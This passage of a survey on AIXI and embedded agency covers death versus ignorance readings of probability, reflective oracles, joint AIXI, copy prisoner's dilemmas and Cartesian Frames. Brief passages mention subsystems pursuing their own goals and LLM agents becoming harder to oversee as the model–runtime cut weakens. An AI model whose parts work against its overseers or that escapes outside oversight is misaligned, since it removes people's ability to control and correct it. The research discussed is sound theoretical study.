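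Subtracting 3 from every reward gives action 1 a reward of −2 and action 2 a reward of −1. The safe policy is then worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent prefers the risky action, because dying ends its losses. If action 2 were safe, subtracting 3 would lower both values by 3 and the order would stay the same. The choice can reverse even when all rewards stay positive. Subtracting 0.75 instead leaves rewards of 0.25 and 1.25, and the policies are then worth 0.25 and about 0.42. Keeping all rewards positive therefore stops an agent from choosing certain death, but does not determine how much risk it will accept.

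### Death or ignorance?

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability has anything to do with death, and write that they know of no strong arguments that the two tend to coincide. Their doubt is reasonable, because AIXI's missing probability combines programs that stop producing output for different reasons. The program that waits for a pulse from a smashed camera stops because of something that happened to the robot. Another program might stop because it is searching for a number that does not exist, which gives the agent no information about its body.

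Their alternative treats the missing probability as ignorance. A program that stops printing has made no prediction about what comes next, so the missing probability could belong to any continuation. The agent values each policy by the worst possible way of distributing that probability. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case is a reward of 0 forever, and the agent behaves exactly as if it would die when the program stopped printing. In the perilous environment, however, the lowest possible reward is 1. The worst case after the program stops is therefore a reward of 1 at every step, which adds 2/3 to the value of always picking 2.

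| How the agent reads the shortfall | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Death, with 3 subtracted from every reward | −2 | −1/3 | 2 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 4/3 | 2 |
| Ignorance, with 3 subtracted from every reward | −2 | −5/3 | 2 |

Reading the shortfall as ignorance removes the odd dependence on the reward scale, since subtracting 3 now lowers both values by 3. But if the shortfall really is a chance of death, the agent takes a risk it would have refused under the death reading. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone is no reason to assume the worst. They describe the death reading as the mainstream view and their own analysis as exploratory.

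### Why survival makes AIXI bolder

AIXI doesn't know its true environment and has to estimate the risk of death from experience. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate tends to 0 in a safe, computable environment, as it should, but also when the environment is dangerous.

The proof compares a risky environment with the safe twin that normalization produces. The twin gives the possible percepts the same relative probabilities but never ends. Suppose the risky environment kills the agent with probability 10% at each step. Each step that AIXI survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment against its twin by 0.9. After 20 steps the factor is 0.9^20, or about 0.12, which is also the chance of surviving that long if the danger is real. If the twin's program is 10 bits longer, the twin starts out about a thousand times less probable than the risky environment, but is just as probable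 after AIXI survives 66 steps. At a constant 10% risk, AIXI would almost never last 100 steps. If it did, the odds would have fallen by a factor of about 38,000, but its chance of dying at the next step would still be 10%.

The arithmetic is correct, since survival is more likely in a safe world. But the agent can only gain evidence for the safe environment, because the one event that would favor the risky one is its own death, which it cannot learn from. Watching other robots die doesn't help AIXI tell the twin environments apart either, because these differ only in whether its own percepts end. This makes Bensinger's remark about learning from the deaths of others more precise. Such deaths can teach AIXI what anvils do to robots, but it has only its prior for judging whether its own percepts would stop.

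AIXI may nevertheless keep believing that a particular action would kill it. In another example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff, which ends the interaction. An AIXI that expects the jump to be fatal never jumps, and only for that reason becomes sure that it will live forever. Surviving without jumping gives it no evidence that the cliff is harmless, so the relative odds it assigns to a deadly cliff and a harmless one don't change.

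### What is left of the anvil argument

The cliff example also applies to an anvil that AIXI has never dropped. AIXI can represent the end of its percepts, contrary to Bensinger's claim, and its design doesn't imply that it will drop the anvil. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and programs that stop producing percepts when the anvil lands have enough initial weight, AIXI will never drop it. But the cliff example assumes this weight without explaining where it comes from, so Bensinger's complaint about the initial weight of such programs survives in a weaker form. Experience can rule out rival accounts of how anvils and robots work, but it can never directly confirm that AIXI's own percepts will stop.

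Hutter expects the anvil problem not to matter in practice, according to Wyeth's comments on *The Problem with AIXI*. AIXI would see its own body through its camera, much as people see their hands when they write, and would form a model of its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions. That model would probably be enough to make it protect its camera and limbs.

The exception is more serious. AIXI has hypotheses that predict its percepts will stop if the anvil destroys the computer. But if the anvil only dents the computer, the percepts continue while the robot chooses its actions badly. Interpreting the shortfall as death doesn't help in that case, and AIXI misjudges the dent just as it misjudged the drink that made it go right for ten cycles.

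## Models that place the agent inside its world (2012 to 2026)

In 2012, Orseau and Ring removed the Cartesian boundary in two stages. First, they moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, but left a separate machine with unlimited computing power to run the code. At each time step, the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines what that program will actually be, which may be different. Such an agent can predict that humans will give it new sensors or better code, which AIXI can't do even in principle. In the second stage, they removed the separate machine, so the environment also runs the agent.

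In this most extreme model, the environment is a Turing machine with several tapes. One tape holds the agent, and the environment reads and writes it like any other working memory. The definition of the best agent is short:

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1\,:\,\ell(\pi_1)\,\le\, l} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

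Here *π*₁ is the program of at most *l* bits that the designers write, and *π*ₜ is whatever the agent's tape holds at time *t*. The function *ρ* gives the probability of the tape's next contents, *u* scores its contents so far, and *γ* sets how much each time step counts.

AIXI's formula maximizes in every future cycle, but this one maximizes only once, at the start, when the designers pick the first program. After that, the environment's laws determine everything that happens. A mushroom that garbles the agent and an anvil that destroys it are both changes to the tape. The model can also represent Soares's Heating Up game, because an environment that runs the agent's calculations can be affected by the heat they give off.

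Orseau and Ring illustrate the idea with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbors. The designers fill in a square of cells that contains a certain pattern, the agent's "heart". The score is 1 at each step while the heart stays intact, and 0 otherwise. Small traveling patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy the heart. The best starting square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and if the square is large enough, it may have to detect and avoid gliders. The heart can drift out of the original square, so the square soon stops marking where the agent is.

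Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. The criticism is fair, because the equation defines the best program without giving any idea of how that program would work. For example, an agent that calculates the effects of its own calculations has to reason about itself. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by scoring every possible program and picking the best one, which may or may not reason about itself. The choice of program also depends on *ρ*, which they admit they know far too little about.

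### Reflective oracles

Later researchers kept more of AIXI and looked for a smaller change. AIXI is missing from its own hypothesis class, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding it is difficult. Suppose two agents play a game, and each has a list of strategies that the other might be using. If the first agent's real strategy is missing from the second agent's list, we can add it. But this changes the second agent's beliefs and therefore its best strategy, which may now be missing from the first agent's list. Adding it there changes the first agent's strategy, and so on. The grain-of-truth problem is to find lists that already contain the best strategies of agents who use those lists.

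Extra computing power alone doesn't place an agent within the class of programs it reasons about. If the programs can consult an oracle that solves the halting problem, an agent that reasons perfectly about them needs a stronger oracle, which puts it outside the class again. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this problem with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program's probability of printing 1 is above a given threshold.

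A program could try to make the oracle wrong by asking whether its own probability of printing 1 is above one half, then printing 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the true probability equals the threshold. If it answers yes or no with equal probability, the program prints 1 half the time, so the probability equals the threshold and the random answer is allowed. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that an oracle can be consistent in this way about all programs at once.

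Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor then built reflective AIXI, whose hypothesis class includes environments that contain other reflective AIXIs. In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Wyeth and Hutter value this result because it gives reflective AIXI a randomized algorithm whose answer improves the longer it runs. Nobody has shown that AIXI itself has such an algorithm without allowing a margin of error. When a program runs forever without printing anything, the oracle arbitrarily assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1. Reflective AIXI therefore never has the shortfall in probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as a chance of death.

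Wyeth and Hutter say the main limitation of reflective AIXI is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it's unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. Its thinking also uses no resources and gives off no heat, so it still can't handle the Heating Up game. The 2015 agent also keeps its Cartesian boundary. It can reason about another agent just like itself, but its hypotheses still take its own actions as inputs.

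### The four problems of "Embedded Agency"

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI surveyed the field in *Embedded Agency* (2019) and divided it into four problems. The first is decision theory. An agent inside the world can't feed different actions into it from outside, so it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if the agent acted differently. The second is embedded world-models. The agent is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete model of a world that includes itself. The third is robust delegation. An agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor must pass its goals on to something that may be smarter than it is. The fourth is subsystem alignment. A part of the agent may pursue its own goal and work against the rest.

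Reflective oracles deal with self-reference, part of the second problem, but not with the agent's limited size. The formal work that followed in 2025 was mostly about how an agent should model itself and what it should conclude from its own actions.

### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter observed that hardly anyone had studied the most obvious way to embed AIXI. Researchers usually assumed that it would fail, but nobody had proved it. Their version, joint AIXI, applies Solomonoff's universal prior to the whole record of alternating actions and percepts, as if a single program had printed all of it. To evaluate an action, the agent adds it to the record and checks which percepts the prior then expects. The weight of hypothesis *i* after history *h* and action *a* is

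$$w_i(h,a) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(ha)}$$

where *w*ᵢ is its initial weight and *ν*ᵢ(*ha*) is the probability it gave to the record, including the action. Hypotheses therefore gain weight by predicting what the agent does, and each action becomes evidence about which world the agent is in. This is a form of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what one would expect on learning that one had taken it. Causal decision theory considers only what the action brings about.

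Joint AIXI can therefore learn that the drink in the earlier example makes the robot go right for ten cycles, which ordinary AIXI never learns. A hypothesis that treats the robot's moves as coin flips gives ten moves to the right a probability of 2^(−10), while one that includes the drink's effect gives them a probability of 1. A single drink thus shifts the odds toward the second hypothesis by a factor of about a thousand.

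But joint AIXI can still overvalue the drink. Like AIXI, it assumes that it will take the best available action in every later cycle. To evaluate going left after drinking, it supposes that it has gone left, which rules out the hypothesis that the drink makes going left impossible.

Wyeth and Hutter then tested joint AIXI on a very simple environment. The agent picks 0 or 1, and the environment returns the same digit as both percept and reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this whatever actions it takes, because a short program that copies its input predicts every percept correctly. Wyeth and Hutter adapted a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that, for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct percept never converges to 1. The probability it gives to the whole series of percepts shrinks to zero, while ordinary AIXI's stays above a positive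 constant.

They also proved that normalizing the probabilities prevents this failure, so that the normalized version learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. Normalization doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong digits, so the unnormalized version also learns not to expect the wrong digit. It fails because it keeps some probability for the record breaking off, which Martin and colleagues would interpret as a groundless expectation of death. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that normalization also works for environments with randomness, but the question is open.

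In the negative theorem, an imagined adversary picks the actions, so the theorem doesn't show that joint AIXI would fail on actions it chose itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, which makes it difficult to prove anything about them. A working agent would follow its own policy, which might never produce the uncomputable sequence that the theorem requires. In the copying environment, always choosing 1 earns the highest possible reward, and the universal prior easily learns to predict an endless row of 1s. Nobody has proved whether joint AIXI would settle on always choosing 1.

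Wyeth and Hutter also describe a compromise in which hypotheses predict both actions and percepts but gain weight only for predicting the percepts. This compromise predicts at least as well as ordinary AIXI, up to a constant factor, for every sequence of actions. It therefore learns the copying environment too, but it no longer learns from the agent's actions.

### Agents that predict their own actions

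Meulemans and colleagues, a Google group that includes Hutter, also have agents predict their actions and percepts together. They call each hypothesis a "universe" because it generates the agent's behavior along with everything else. Unlike Wyeth and Hutter, they use reflective oracles to construct a hypothesis class that contains all computable universes and universes inhabited by agents of this kind. The agent's hypotheses then include its own behavior, and its predictions about itself and others converge to the truth. Meulemans and colleagues no longer have to assume that an adversary picks the agent's actions.

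Some of their agents also use these self-predictions to plan. Such an agent looks for the best next action, but assumes that afterward it will behave as its model predicts, rather than as well as possible. Elliot Catt and colleagues had introduced this method in 2023 with Self-AIXI, which keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. After enough experience with the drink, an agent that plans this way would expect ten moves to the right and value the drink at 1 instead of 6. If it expected to keep going left when sober, it would refuse the drink. But the proof that this method eventually plans as well as a full planner needs an extra condition, which Meulemans and colleagues show does not hold for Solomonoff's prior. They address this by having the agent search further ahead as time goes on.

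They apply their theory to the prisoner's dilemma between copies, which Yudkowsky had used against AIXI in 2003. In their version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The game repeats, but the agents care only about the current round. The agents are identical but don't know it. Each initially assigns probability *α* to its opponent being a copy, and the remaining probability to the opponent's strategy being an independent draw from a range of possible strategies.

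Against an independent opponent, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. Against a copy, cooperating earns 1 more. The agent therefore cooperates once it thinks that its opponent is more likely than not to be a copy. If *α* is small, both agents begin by defecting. But copies always make the same move, while independent players match only by chance, so each round of mutual defection is evidence that the opponent is a copy. If *m* is the probability that an independently drawn strategy would have defected in every round so far, the agent starts cooperating when

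$$\alpha > \frac{m}{1+m}$$

With *α* = 0.1, this happens when *m* falls below 1/9, and both agents then cooperate forever. But *m* can't fall below the probability of drawing a strategy that always defects against a defector. If that probability is 5%, agents with *α* below about 0.048 never start cooperating.

So the outcome depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that *α* should be large, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that under Solomonoff's prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

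They present this as a form of cooperation that agents with a Cartesian boundary can't achieve, but another of their examples weakens the claim. A Cartesian agent that gives probability *α* to an environment that copies its current action also learns to cooperate above the same threshold. It cooperates because it falsely believes that its move causes the opponent's move. The embedded agent has a correct explanation for why the moves match, and a reason to expect them to match beforehand.

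The example also assumes evidential decision theory. An agent that considered only the causal effects of its move would defect, even if it knew its opponent was a copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential decision theory partly because it allows this kind of cooperation, so the result is not independent evidence for the theory.

### Choosing, deriving or keeping the boundary

Even these embedded agents have a record that alternates between actions and percepts, so someone has to decide beforehand which events are actions and which are percepts. Garrabrant's *Cartesian Frames* (2020) treats any boundary between agent and environment as one of many ways to describe the same world. A frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a table that gives the resulting world for each pair of options. One frame might count a robot's arm as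 part of the agent and another as part of the environment, and the theory describes how such frames are related.

The boundary between agent and environment can also follow from the physics of a world. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) represent the agent as a finite automaton running inside a larger computation, such as the Game of Life. They prove that the automaton is equivalent to an ordinary agent interacting with a separate environment if the outside world can affect its internal state only through its inputs. An anvil that smashed the automaton would break this condition, because it would change the internal state directly. Because the automaton is finite, there is also always some behavior it can't produce.

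Wyeth would rather modify AIXI than replace it. In their paper on joint AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter say the most direct modifications are seriously neglected and call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They also think the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's original decision to give Cartesian agents a universal prior of their own.

### "Cartesian" as a name for a software design

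*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) uses "Cartesian" in a different sense, to describe a common way of building agents from large language models. The trained model produces text, such as plans and requests to use tools. Ordinary software around it, called the runtime, assembles the model's prompts, stores its memories, runs the tools, enforces permissions, and determines when to retry or stop. The "cut" is the interface between the model and the runtime, which carries only text and structured commands.

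This design lets developers record and restrict what the agent does without retraining the model. But small changes to a prompt's format can change the agent's behavior considerably, and the model can't use information that the interface doesn't carry. In brains, by contrast, prediction and control are closely intertwined. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* treats the cut as a design decision and makes no metaphysical claim. It predicts that the cut will weaken as models learn from experience with tools when to stop, what to remember and how to recover from errors, which would make the agents more capable but harder to oversee from outside.

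Yudkowsky's boundary separates a whole agent from its world. It is a modelling assumption that no physical agent satisfies exactly. The cut, by contrast, runs through a language-model agent, between two pieces of software, and engineers can make it stronger or weaker. However strong the cut is, the agent remains embedded, because people can copy its weights, edit its memories or switch off its computer. A theorist can also model a human as a Cartesian agent, although the human brain has no such cut.
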